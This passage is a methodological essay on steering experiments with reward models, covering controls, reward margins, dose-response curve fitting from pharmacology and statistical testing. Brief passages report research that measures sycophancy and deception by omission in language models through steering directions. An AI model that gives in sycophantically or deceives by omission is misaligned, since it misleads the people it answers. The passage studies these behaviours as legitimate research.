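Steering late in the network leaves few layers to process the change, so the result may depend almost entirely on the angle between the feature and the reward direction. Nadaf reports this angle as a cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In Skywork, the cosines for the six concepts ran from 0.245 to 0.340 and the slopes from 0.711 to 1.002. Dividing each slope by its cosine gives a nearly constant number, between 2.82 and 2.95. Up to that constant factor, one could have predicted the slopes from the directions alone, without steering. One would expect this pattern if the added vector travelled along the residual stream to the reward head and later layers hardly reacted to it.

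Such a result is a real injection effect but gives little information about how the model uses the feature. A researcher can check for it by comparing the measured slope with the slope implied by the angle. In ArmoRM the same ratio varied more than twofold, perhaps because ArmoRM combines 19 objectives and Nadaf used their average as its reward direction.

Researchers usually steer language models at the middle layers. Scherbakov and colleagues tried every layer in the middle third. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and storm, tried 28 layers at 8 strengths each and found the middle ones most effective. In Skywork, Nadaf projected each layer's activation onto the reward direction and found that the margin reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. Steering at a middle layer therefore intervenes before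 most of the visible preference forms.

Picking the best of many settings inflates the measured effect. If steering had no effect, the largest of 224 independent results would still lie about 2.8 standard errors above zero on average. Results from neighbouring layers and doses are not independent, so the real inflation would be smaller, but not zero. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of texts and measuring the effect on another. If they pick the best layer for the tested feature, they should also pick the best layer for each control direction.

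The choice of which tokens to steer matters because the reward head reads only the last token. Steering that token alone leaves the model's activations for the rest of the response unchanged. Steering the prompt as well as the response may change how the model interprets the question. Steering every response token best matches a claim about a property of the response, but the effect may depend on the response's length. After a 100-token prompt, a 50-token response makes up a third of the tokens that the last position can attend to, while a 500-token response makes up five sixths. The same dose per token can therefore have a stronger effect on the longer response.

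Researchers also have to choose which tokens to read activations from when they build the direction. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes two common choices, the final token of the prompt and an average over the response tokens. The choice can reverse a result. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports an experiment on language models in which a measure of deception by omission was 49.7 without steering. Subtracting a direction taken from the prompt lowered it to 14.2 at the strongest dose. Subtracting a direction for the same concept taken from the response raised it to 61.1 at that dose, although both directions lowered it at a third of the dose.

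### Reward and reward margin

Suppose a reward model gives response A 4.8 points and response B 3.0. The margin is 1.8, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people prefer A with probability σ(1.8), or 86%. Now steer both responses with the same vector, and suppose that each score rises by 2 points. The raw reward curve looks impressive, but the predicted preference has not changed:

σ((4.8 + 2) − (3.0 + 2)) = σ(4.8 − 3.0) = σ(1.8)

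The table compares this case with two others in which A or B gains more.

| Change in A | Change in B | New margin | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +2.0 | 1.8 | 86% |
| +2.0 | +1.2 | 2.6 | 93% |
| +0.5 | +2.0 | 0.3 | 57% |

In the last row, the rewards of both responses rise, but the model's preference for A becomes much weaker. A plot of average reward would not distinguish this result from a case where steering strengthened the preference for A.

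Steering at the reward head adds the same α(w · v) to every score, so it always cancels out of the difference between two responses' scores. Steering at an earlier layer can affect responses differently, because later layers combine the added vector with each text's existing activations.

Raw reward is still worth reporting because the injection claim is about raw reward, and because its change equals the margin between a steered response and its own unsteered copy. An unchanged margin between two responses also doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant to preferences. Suppose the reward rises linearly by 0.9 points per standard deviation of a feature. Steering responses A and B equally will never change their margin. But if A naturally has 0.2 standard deviations more of the feature than B, and if natural activation acts like injected activation, the feature contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18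 points to A's lead. If A and B naturally have the same amount, the feature contributes nothing to the margin, whatever the slope.

A good report gives the change in raw reward, the change in margin when both responses receive the same dose, and the typical difference in the feature between responses to the same prompt. It should also give the share of pairs whose order changes. Steering might raise the margin by one point in half of the pairs and lower it by one point in the rest, so that the average change is zero even though the order changes in many pairs.

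### What the controls rule out

Controls separate the effects of the feature from the score changes that any large enough disturbance can cause. The normalisation layer before the reward head can produce such a change. Suppose the activation there has length 100, and steering adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to both the activation and the reward direction. The combined length is 125, so the layer shrinks the original activation to 80% of its previous size. A margin of 1.8 falls to 1.44, even though the added vector has no component along the reward direction.

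| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random directions of matched size | Any disturbance this large would have the same effect |
| Directions from irrelevant contrasts | Any direction that ordinary text uses would have the same effect |
| Reversed sign | The effect is general damage, or the direction has the wrong sign |
| SAE reconstruction with no edit | The SAE's errors changed the reward |
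| Reward direction | The intervention or the measurement does not work |

**Random directions.** A test from November 2026 shows why a random control needs a baseline for comparison. Fel and colleagues looked for a sycophancy direction in the language model OLMo 3 7B, using a measure from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The model answers a factual multiple-choice question, the user objects, and the researchers record how often the model changes its answer. Fel and colleagues built their best direction from pairs of replies to the same objection, one giving in and the other standing firm. They steered at the layer where the effect was largest, and the share of changed answers ranged from 90% to 0% across doses. A random direction also lowered the share, to 43%.

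Whether that is a substantial effect depends on the unsteered rate, which varies greatly with the questions and objections. Blank and colleagues measured a rate of 12% for OLMo before preference training, using 1,000 questions and 11 objections. Fel and colleagues tested the same version with 280 questions and 17 objections, and the model gave in during 2,217 (47%) of the 4,706 conversations that began with a correct answer. If the steering test started near 47%, the random direction moved the outcome by only about 4 points. If it started at 70%, the shift was 27 points. In either case, the sycophancy direction had a far wider range. A study should report the unsteered rate from the same run next to its control so that readers can tell whether the random direction had almost no effect or a large one.

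In other experiments, random directions had effects of various sizes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* averages three random directions at three standard deviations and reports a rise in sycophancy of 4.0 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 2.6. With only 20 prompts, this result is consistent with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 9 points. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the share of outputs classed as "social" by 6.6 and 7.8 points at the two highest strengths, but the intended directions still differed from it by 18 to 34 points. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left a score for the use of analogies at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

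A steering experiment needs more than one random direction as a control. In the deception experiment, six random directions gave values between 40.2 and 63.8 at the strongest dose, against a baseline of 49.7. A researcher who drew only one might have reported a fall of 9.5 points or a rise of 14.1. The number of draws also limits how strong the comparison can be. A tested direction no different from the random ones would still have the largest effect one time in seven with 6 random directions, and one time in 21 with 20.

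Matching vectors by length may also be too lenient, because a random direction may have little effect on later layers and so disturb the network less than the tested one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore describes a stricter control, which matches directions by how much they change a language model's output on unrelated prompts. The real directions increased the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while both these controls and length-matched controls stayed near zero. A reward model has no next-token probabilities to compare, but a researcher could instead match directions by how far they move the final activation on unrelated texts.

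**Irrelevant contrasts.** A random direction also differs from a feature in that ordinary text may hardly vary along it. A better comparison is a direction computed the same way from a contrast that should not matter, such as answers about gardening and answers about cooking. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses a similar control, keeping the original examples but shuffling the labels before computing the direction. Those directions also had almost no effect.

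Nadaf's results for six concepts show why this control is needed for Skywork. The confidence direction raised the reward by 0.766 points per unit and the hedging direction by 0.711, although confidence and hedging are close to opposites. It seems more likely that the two directions share something that raises the reward, such as fluent or careful writing, than that Skywork rewards both confidence and hedging where each is appropriate. If a gardening direction also gave a slope of 0.7, neither result would be strong evidence about confidence or hedging.

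**The reversed sign.** General damage tends to push the outcome the same way whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector. The two parts are easy to separate. If R(α) is the average reward at dose α, then

directional part = [R(α) − R(−α)] / 2

shared part = [R(α) + R(−α)] / 2 − R(0)

If adding the vector raises the reward by 1.2 points and subtracting it lowers the reward by 0.4, the directional part is 0.8 and the shared part is 0.4. A large shared part does not necessarily mean damage, since a real effect can be stronger in one direction. In the storm experiment, for example, turning calm prose stormy was easier than the reverse. A random direction will also have a directional part at small doses, so comparing the two signs cannot replace the other controls.

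Running both signs also protects against a direction that points the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that vectors computed from average activations had the wrong sign in most layers on three of its four tasks.

Such an error can even produce a false zero, as Bal found in an SAE audit published in July 2026. Bal matched each known feature to the SAE feature with the closest direction and ignored the sign, so exactly opposite directions counted as equally close. The steering code always pushed the SAE feature upwards. In one test case the match pointed the opposite way, with a weight of −0.82, so the push drove the output down. The network's last step replaces negative numbers with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. With the correct sign, the effect was positive. Bal rewrote the software to require the sign before the steering test can run.

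A reward head has no such step, so a sign error there would produce a falling curve. But earlier layers and SAE encoders can clip values in the same way. An effect of exactly zero is suspicious, since even an irrelevant direction usually changes a score slightly.

Some steering code replaces the activation h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and then increases a feature. These experiments need a control run that uses the reconstruction without the edit, because the reconstruction's errors can also change the reward. Suppose the reward is 4.8 with the original activation, 4.1 with the plain reconstruction, and 4.5 with the reconstruction and the increased feature. Increasing the feature raises the reward by 0.4 over the plain reconstruction, and this comparison isolates the edit. Comparing with the original run instead would show a drop of 0.3, because that difference includes the effect of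 the SAE's errors. A simpler method is to leave h in place and add only a multiple of the feature's decoder direction, which keeps the SAE's errors out of the network.

**The reward direction.** Steering along the reward direction w is a positive control, a test in which the effect should certainly appear. At the head, a dose α of the unit vector w/‖w‖ changes the reward by exactly α‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the measured change differs, something is wrong with the code, and a flat curve for the tested feature is not evidence that the feature has no effect. The control also gives a scale for comparing slopes, because no other unit vector can have a steeper slope at the head. At earlier layers the exact prediction no longer holds, but the reward is still likely to rise clearly.

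When the outcome is the margin, the researcher must apply this control to only one of the two responses. Steering both at the head would add the same amount to each score, so the margin would stay the same even if the experiment were working.

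## Fitting a curve and comparing features

A sweep gives the average change in reward at each dose, for the tested feature and for each control direction. Fitting a curve reduces these averages to two or three numbers, which makes features easier to compare. But the fit assumes a shape for the curve, and some of the numbers can depend more on that assumption than on the data.

### Candidate curves

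In these formulas d is the dose, R is the average reward, and Δ is its average change from the unsteered run.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Δ = βd | Each unit of dose adds β points |
| Threshold-linear | Δ = β · max(0, d − t) | Nothing happens below dose t, and above it each unit adds β points |
| Emax | Δ = Emax · d / (EC50 + d) | The effect approaches a ceiling, Emax, and reaches half of it at EC50 |
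| Hill | Δ = Emax · dⁿ / (EC50ⁿ + dⁿ) | As Emax, but n sets the steepness; above 1 the curve is S-shaped |
| Four-parameter logistic | R = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(d − m))) | Reward moves from a floor L to a ceiling U, halfway at m, with steepness k |
| Quadratic | Δ = β₁d − β₂d² | The effect peaks at d = β₁ / 2β₂ and then falls |

The Hill function is named after the physiologist Archibald Hill, who used it in 1910 to describe how haemoglobin binds oxygen, not after Austin Bradford Hill.

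The Emax and Hill formulas only make sense for doses of zero or more, so a researcher who steers in both directions has to fit each side separately or use the logistic. Pharmacologists usually put the logarithm of the dose into the logistic, which turns it into a Hill function with a free baseline. With raw doses of both signs, the midpoint m can easily fall at zero, and then it doesn't measure how much steering the feature needs.

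The linear curve seems a better starting point for reward models than Emax, the standard choice for drugs. The FDA, the US drug regulator, cites an analysis of 33 drugs in which the Emax model adequately described all but one. But drugs act on a limited number of receptors, while a reward head has no such built-in limit, and Nadaf's sweeps were close to straight lines.

Fitting extra parameters also takes extra data. In an example from UCLA OARC, the university's research computing office, a four-parameter fit to eight doses located the curve's rise fairly precisely but hardly constrained its steepness. The estimate of EC50 was 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.01, while the estimate of n was 12.4, with an interval from −14 to 39.

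### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish between potency and efficacy, which people conflate when they call a drug "strong". Potency is where the curve sits along the dose axis, and a lower EC50 means a higher potency. Efficacy is the maximum height the curve can reach. The Merck Veterinary Manual's *Log-concentration vs response curves* plots two drugs that reach the same maximum, with EC50s of 10 and 100, and a third with an EC50 of 10 and a lower maximum.

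Features can differ in the same two ways. Suppose feature A has an Emax of 4 points and an EC50 of 0.5, and feature B has an Emax of 8 points and an EC50 of 4.

| Dose | Effect of A | Effect of B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.69 | 4.80 | 0.77 |

A researcher who ran only one dose could conclude that A matters more, that B does, or that they are equal.

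Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found the same problem in real sweeps of language models steered in ordinary chat and as agents with tools. The usual way to compare two such settings is a gain ratio, the effect in one divided by the effect in the other at the same dose. Pinto recalculated this ratio across whole sweeps in five comparisons. In every one it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so whether the agent setting "amplified" steering depended on the dose. The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.84 to 10.05 in one comparison with Qwen2.5-7B.

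Pinto instead fitted a four-parameter logistic in each setting and subtracted the chat midpoint from the agent midpoint. In Llama the midpoint rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting, a shift of +1.0 (95% interval 0.8 to 1.3). In Qwen it fell from 33.0 to 20.6, a shift of −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9). Llama needed more steering as an agent and Qwen needed less, but their gain ratios at some doses, 1.00 and 1.04, did not reflect these shifts.

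EC50 differences are in the units of the dose, so a ratio of EC50s is safer when dose scales differ. Gemma-3-12B had a shift of −886, about 70 times as large as Qwen's, but its doses ran to 4,096. The two shifts were nearly the same as a proportion, with the agent midpoint at 62% of the chat midpoint in Gemma and 63% in Qwen. The size of a shift also depended on the type of curve fitted. Across five types, the estimates for a single comparison differed by up to a factor of three, although the sign never changed.

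### An EC50 with no upper limit

All of this assumes that we can locate EC50 with the sweep, and often we can't. Suppose a researcher steers 100 texts at six doses, measured in standard deviations, and gets the average changes in the second column below. Each average has a standard error of 0.2. We treat the six errors as independent to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Dose | Observed change | Straight line | Emax, EC50 = 4.9 | Emax, EC50 = 2 |
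|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.63 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.44 | 2.24 | 2.08 |
| 12 | not run | 9.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The best straight line through zero has the slope

β = Σdy / Σd² = 18.5 / 22.75 = 0.81

where y is the observed change. Its squared errors add up to 0.166. For the Emax curve, the researcher can fix EC50, find the best Emax by the same kind of calculation, and repeat this for many values of EC50. The smallest sum of squared errors is 0.039, at an EC50 of 4.9 and an Emax of 5.9. Neither number is within reach of the data, since the highest dose was 3 and the largest change was 2.3.

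A 95% interval for EC50 contains every value that fits almost as well as the best one. The usual cut-off is

(squared errors at this EC50 − 0.039) / 0.2² ≤ 3.84

All values above about 1.5 pass, and there is no upper limit. The straight line passes too, with (0.166 − 0.039) / 0.04 = 3.2. It is the limiting case of the Emax curve, because when d is much smaller than EC50,

Emax · d / (EC50 + d) ≈ (Emax / EC50) · d

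Without a plateau, the data mainly determine the ratio of Emax to EC50, because doubling both barely changes the curve at the doses in the sweep.

More texts would help somewhat. If 400 texts gave the same averages, the standard error would be 0.1 and the interval would run from 2.6 to 13. A much higher dose would help more, because at 12 standard deviations the three curves give 9.8, 4.2 and 3.0 points. But that dose is far outside the natural range, and a plateau there might reflect damage rather than a property of the feature.

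Software often reports such cases as a failure to converge. Aletti, Flournoy and colleagues (2024) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation under the Emax Model* that the cause can be the data, because some datasets have no best-fitting Emax curve. For example, the fit may keep improving as the curve approaches a straight line. Some researchers avoid this by restricting EC50 to a fixed range, such as 0.015 to 1,500. If the fit stops at 1,500, however, the estimate is just the limit the researcher chose. A better solution is to estimate 1/EC50, as Groth proposes in *Alternative parameterisations of saturable (Emax) models allowing for nesting of non-saturable models*. A straight line then corresponds to exactly zero, and the interval in the example becomes an ordinary one, from 0 to 0.65.

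Poorly determined EC50 estimates can also come out too low. In *Decoding cell signaling via optimal transport and information theory* (2026), the responses of one set of cells showed no clear S-shape over the doses tested, and the Hill fits gave spuriously small EC50 values.

For curves without a plateau, Schoemaker, van Gerven and Cohen (1998), in *Estimating potency for the Emax-model without attaining maximal effects*, recommend reporting the initial slope, Emax/EC50. In the example, the slope is 1.2 points per standard deviation, with an interval that is wide but bounded on both sides, from about 0.8 to 2.0. The effect at a dose in the middle of the sweep varies even less. At two standard deviations, all three curves give between 1.63 and 1.73 points. This mid-sweep effect is probably the most useful number for comparing features in a reward model, as long as the researcher picks the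 dose beforehand.

A sweep that goes too far can mislead as badly as one that stops too early. In one of Pinto's comparisons, with OLMo-2-7B, the response in the agent setting was 0.995 at dose 30 and about zero at dose 43, where hardly any of the model's output was coherent. The fitted curve fell between those two doses, with a midpoint of 37.1. Subtracting the chat midpoint of 16.7 gave a shift of +20.4, which would have been the largest positive shift in the study. Pinto also calculated the shift directly from the doses at which the observed responses crossed one half, and got −3.6. Pinto excluded the case and did not treat −3.6 as the corrected answer.

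Calculating both numbers is an easy check. They had opposite signs in the two cases that Pinto's separate test for a usable dose range had ruled out, and the same sign in the other six.

### Choosing a shape without fixing it in advance

A researcher who tries several curves and reports the best one as if it were the only one tried will be overconfident. Drug developers address this problem with MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling), which Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson proposed in 2005. *Request for CHMP Qualification Opinion* (Bornkamp, Bretz and Pinheiro, 2013) describes the steps. Before the trial, the team lists several plausible shapes and turns each into a contrast, a set of weights that add up to zero. After the trial, they test every contrast, correcting for multiple tests. If at least one passes, they choose one of the shapes that passed, or average them, and use the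 result to estimate a dose.

For a straight line and six equally spaced doses, the weights are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Applied to the invented data, they give

−5(0.6) − 3(0.9) − 1(1.5) + 1(1.7) + 3(1.9) + 5(2.3) = 11.7

The standard error of this sum is 1.67, so the test statistic is 7.0. The weights for an Emax curve with an EC50 of 1 give a statistic of 6.9. Both results are extremely strong evidence of a rise, but together they provide almost no evidence about its shape.

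The choice of shape can still change the estimated dose a great deal. Bornkamp and colleagues give an example with 100 patients, divided equally among a placebo and four doses between 0.05 and 1. All four candidate shapes passed the test. The estimated dose for an improvement of 0.4 was 0.15 with a logarithmic curve, 0.28 with a quadratic, 0.72 with a straight line and 0.78 with an exponential.

MCP-Mod needs at least four doses, including zero, to fit a curve. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology for model-based design* (2014) mentions a rule of thumb of four to seven active doses over a more than tenfold range, with three to seven candidate shapes. By that rule, a steering sweep that ends at 3 standard deviations would need an active dose below 0.3. In drug trials, adding doses means fewer patients at each, but a reward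 model can score every text at every dose, so there is little reason to limit the number of doses in a steering experiment.

Order-restricted trend tests assume only that the effect never falls as the dose rises, so they don't need a list of shapes. Williams' test compares the highest dose with zero, then the next highest, and stops at the first dose without a significant effect. Bartholomew's test compares a flat line with the best-fitting set of averages that never decreases. For example, if the observed averages were 1.7 and then 1.5, it would replace both with 1.6.

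The FDA reviewed simulations that compared MCP-Mod with a trend test similar to Bartholomew's, using 75 patients per dose. When the true curve rose and then fell, MCP-Mod detected an effect in 80% of trials and the trend test in 68%. When the true curve was a convex shape missing from MCP-Mod's list of candidate curves, the rates were 73% for MCP-Mod and 76% for the trend test. Steering curves can also rise and then fall, so including a quadratic among the candidates seems safer than assuming the reward never falls.

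In a reward model, however, passing any of these tests against a flat line is weak evidence, because steering along most directions changes the reward. Applying the tests to the gap between the feature's curve and the average curve of the control directions is more informative.

Toxicologists often summarise a curve by its benchmark dose, the dose at which the fitted response reaches a size fixed in advance. They usually base safety limits on the lower end of its confidence interval. For steering, the fixed size could be a share of the model's usual reward margin. With a fixed size of one point, the invented data give a benchmark dose of 1.23 with the straight line, 1.00 with the best Emax curve and 0.81 with an EC50 of 2. These estimates are much closer together than the EC50s because they all lie within the range of doses the researcher ran.

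Using the smallest statistically significant dose instead would be a mistake. The FDA's review cites a 1995 argument that this dose gets smaller as the sample grows, regardless of what size of effect matters in practice.

### Variation between prompts

The calculation above treated the errors at different doses as independent, but they are not independent in a real sweep because the same texts appear at every dose. Suppose each of 100 prompts has its own straight line, and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the average slope is then 0.6/√100 = 0.06. A researcher who treats the 600 scores from six doses as independent observations will get about 0.024, which is too small by a factor of √6. Adding more doses would shrink this incorrect estimate further, even with the same 100 prompts.

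Resampling by prompt avoids the mistake. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw of a prompt includes all its responses and their scores at every dose. The researcher refits the curve to this sample, then repeats the draw and the refit several thousand times. The middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. To compare two features, the researcher should use the same draws for both, so that differences between prompts largely cancel.

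Some resamples will produce a curve so close to a straight line that it has no finite EC50. Discarding these would make the interval too narrow, so the researcher should count them as infinite and report how many there were. Pinto used 10,000 resamples and kept each item's chat and agent results together. But the analysis excluded incoherent outputs, which left only 8 pairs at one dose in a comparison that began with 200 items. A reward model returns a score for every text at every dose, so no items are lost, though a score from badly disturbed activations may mean little.

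An average curve can also have a shape that no individual prompt's curve has. Suppose the reward jumps by 2 points at a dose of 0.5 for a third of prompts, at 1.5 for another third, and at 2.5 for the rest. The average change at doses of 1, 2 and 3 is then 0.67, 1.33 and 2.00, which is a straight line, although every prompt responds in a single step. Since a steering experiment produces a full curve for each prompt, its report should plot a sample of these curves and give the spread of their slopes.

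### Testing thousands of features

The SAE in Shi and colleagues' safety study has 16,384 features. If none of them affected the reward, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 819 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature here would need an effect of about 4.7 standard errors to count as significant. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. At a rate of 10%, a researcher who reports 200 features should expect up to about 20 of them to be false discoveries.

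Either correction still requires comparing features with control directions, and the number of controls limits how small the p-value can be. A feature that beats all N random directions has a p-value of 1/(N + 1) at best, so reaching the Bonferroni level for 16,384 features would take more than 327,000 random directions.

It takes less compute to screen all the features on one set of prompts and retest the best 20 on another, as with the choice of layer. The corrected significance level is then 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which 399 random directions are enough to reach.

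### Watching results as they arrive

Researchers often look at a sweep while it is running and stop when the result seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval does not account for this. If there is no effect, someone who checks five times at evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will still find one about 14% of the time, instead of 5%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a remedy from statistics called a confidence sequence to experiments that intervene on a network's internals. It is a series of intervals, one after each observation, constructed so that the probability that all of them contain the true average is at least 95%. The researcher can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. For scores between 0 and 1, an ordinary interval based on Hoeffding's inequality extends on either side of the average by

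√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of observations and δ is the permitted error, here 0.05. The simplest confidence sequence replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points. At 2,000 observations, this widens the margin from 0.030 to 0.070.

Asiaee also uses a method based on betting, which gives much narrower intervals. For every candidate value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new score Y:

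new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(Y − m))

The gambler sets the stake λ before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval excludes every m for which the capital reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the capital grows quickly for wrong values of m. In tests on the small language model GPT-2, the margin at 2,000 observations was about 0.005. Asiaee needed 102 observations with betting, and 1,875 with the Hoeffding version, to confirm that restoring 13 attention heads recovered at least 90% of a behaviour on average.

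The choice of confidence interval can change the result of a comparison. Asiaee ran two ways of simplifying a network on the same inputs, and their scores differed by 0.033. The margin of error was 0.067 with the Hoeffding interval and 0.016 with the betting interval, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

Rewards have no fixed range, so these methods don't apply to them directly. A researcher could clip extreme changes in reward at limits set beforehand, but the result would describe the average clipped change. The predicted preference σ(margin) needs no clipping because it already lies between 0 and 1. A researcher testing many features must again divide the permitted error among them or use a version of false discovery control that allows continuous monitoring.

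Asiaee separates estimating a quantity from showing that it captures the causal structure of interest, and the method does only the former.

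## When a rising curve counts as evidence

Steering a reward model along most directions makes the reward either rise or fall steadily over a modest range of doses, even when the direction is unrelated to the property under test. An unrelated direction can therefore produce a reward that rises at every dose, which researchers usually treat as evidence.

### Why most directions give a monotone curve

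A curve is monotone if it only rises or only falls. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse how a network's output responds when a researcher changes one internal activation. For a dose α of a direction v, their expansion comes to

R(α) = R(0) + sα + ½cα² + remainder

Here s is the slope at zero dose, c is the curvature, and the remainder is negligible when the dose is small. Without the remainder, the slope at dose α is s + cα, so the curve turns only once, at α = −s/c.

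Suppose the curvature is −0.05. If a direction's slope at zero dose is 0.3 points per standard deviation, its curve peaks at six standard deviations, so a sweep from −3 to 3 covers only the rising part. Only directions with slopes between −0.15 and 0.15 peak within that sweep. If the doses run from −0.5 to 0.5, the slope has to be between −0.025 and 0.025, and few directions are that flat.

The curvature is hard to guess from the steered layer alone. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the changed component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But a researcher can calculate c directly with two backward passes. Zhang and Wang's reliability score, |½cα²| / |sα|, is the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the linear term. It equals one half at the turning point. If the score is far below one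 half at the largest dose and the remainder is small, the curve was certain to be monotone before the sweep.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show roughly how far the straight part of the dose-response curve extends. They steered SAE features in four language models and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with a straight-line prediction from the gradient at zero dose. At a dose of a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. At doses scaled to each feature's largest natural activation, the prediction still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that dose, most effects differed from the prediction by more than 50%. If reward models behave similarly, a steady rise or fall is the normal result over most of a feature's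 natural range.

A steady rise in reward is less surprising than a steady rise in a token's probability, because token probabilities must add up to one and rewards have no such constraint. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied a simplified language model in which steering changes every token's raw score linearly. Most tokens' probabilities still rise to a peak and then fall, because other tokens' scores grow faster.

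### Noise is the wrong comparison

Noise is not a serious rival explanation for a rising curve, because a reward model gives practically the same score each time it processes the same text with the same dose. A rising curve is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem from the 1-in-720 chance that the average rewards at six doses would fall in increasing order if they were independent random numbers.

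A likelihood ratio makes the comparison explicit:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the rival explanation is true)

The more serious alternative explanation is that v is an arbitrary direction with no special connection to the property. About half of such directions give a rising curve. The table is based on the assumptions that a rise is certain if the claim is true and that the researcher initially gave the claim a 10% chance.

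| Rival explanation | Chance of a steady rise | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 1 in 720 | 720 | 98.8% |
| Arbitrary direction, with its sign fixed beforehand | About 1 in 2 | 2 | 18% |
| Arbitrary direction, reversed if the reward falls | About 1 | 1 | 10% |

Adding more doses does not help, because about half of all arbitrary directions would still produce a steady rise across twelve doses, even though noise would produce one only once in 479 million sweeps. Researchers can estimate the share of arbitrary directions that do this by running control directions and counting how many rise at every dose. If 9 out of 20 do, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

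Some experiments on language models seem to contradict this argument. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no clear trend in how often a model declined to answer as the strength of random directions increased. But each answer is counted as either a refusal or not, so small changes in the underlying probabilities may leave the count unchanged. Averaging over several random directions also hides their effects, because some raise the outcome and others lower it.

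*GEMS* (2026) measured probabilities directly. It tested random vectors in 18 conditions, counting in how many of 50 trials each vector raised the probability of a group of words. The share averaged about 48% but ranged from 10% to 76%. If the vectors had no effect, nearly all the shares would have fallen between 36% and 64%, so at least some of the vectors had consistent effects, in opposite directions that mostly cancelled out in the average.

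### Six straight lines in Skywork

Nadaf's sweeps for six concepts show that a rising line can add little information beyond a direction's cosine with the reward direction. Across doses of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, the reward in Skywork rose in nearly straight lines for all six concepts. The slopes were almost proportional to the cosines, and the fifth column of the table lists the slopes predicted by multiplying each cosine by 2.90, the average ratio of slope to cosine.

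| Concept | Cosine, Skywork | Slope, Skywork | Slope ÷ cosine | 2.90 × cosine | Slope ÷ cosine, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.99 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | 0.94 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.84 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.83 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.76 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.71 | 0.079 |

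All six predictions are within 3% of the measured slopes.

Nadaf does not state which layer these curves come from. The library's default is the final layer, where it adds the vector to the last token's activation. Only the normalisation layer and the reward head remain after that point. If the normalisation divides the activation by q, the change in reward is about

α(w · v) / q = α × (‖w‖ / q) × cosine

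The factor ‖w‖/q is the same for every concept because it depends only on the reward head and the texts. This would explain the straight lines and the constant ratio. The small deviations probably come from other details of the normalisation. Several layers after the injection would probably have changed the six vectors differently, so the near-constant ratio suggests that Nadaf steered at or near the end of the network.

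ArmoRM's ratios vary much more, probably because the weights on its 19 objectives depend on the prompt, and no single direction can capture that. Each slope still has the same sign as its cosine, including the negative slope for verbosity.

The cosines come from a comparison of texts. To build each direction, Nadaf averaged the difference in activation between positive and negative examples of the concept and scaled the result to length one. At the reward head, ignoring normalisation, this means that

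w · v = (average reward of positive examples − average reward of negative examples) / length of the average difference

Suppose the confident examples scored 6 points higher than their counterparts, and the average difference in activation had length 8. The slope would then be 0.75, whatever caused the 6-point gap. Although the researcher controls the dose, the slope is only an observational gap between two groups of texts divided by a length, and anything besides confidence that differed between the groups contributes to that gap.

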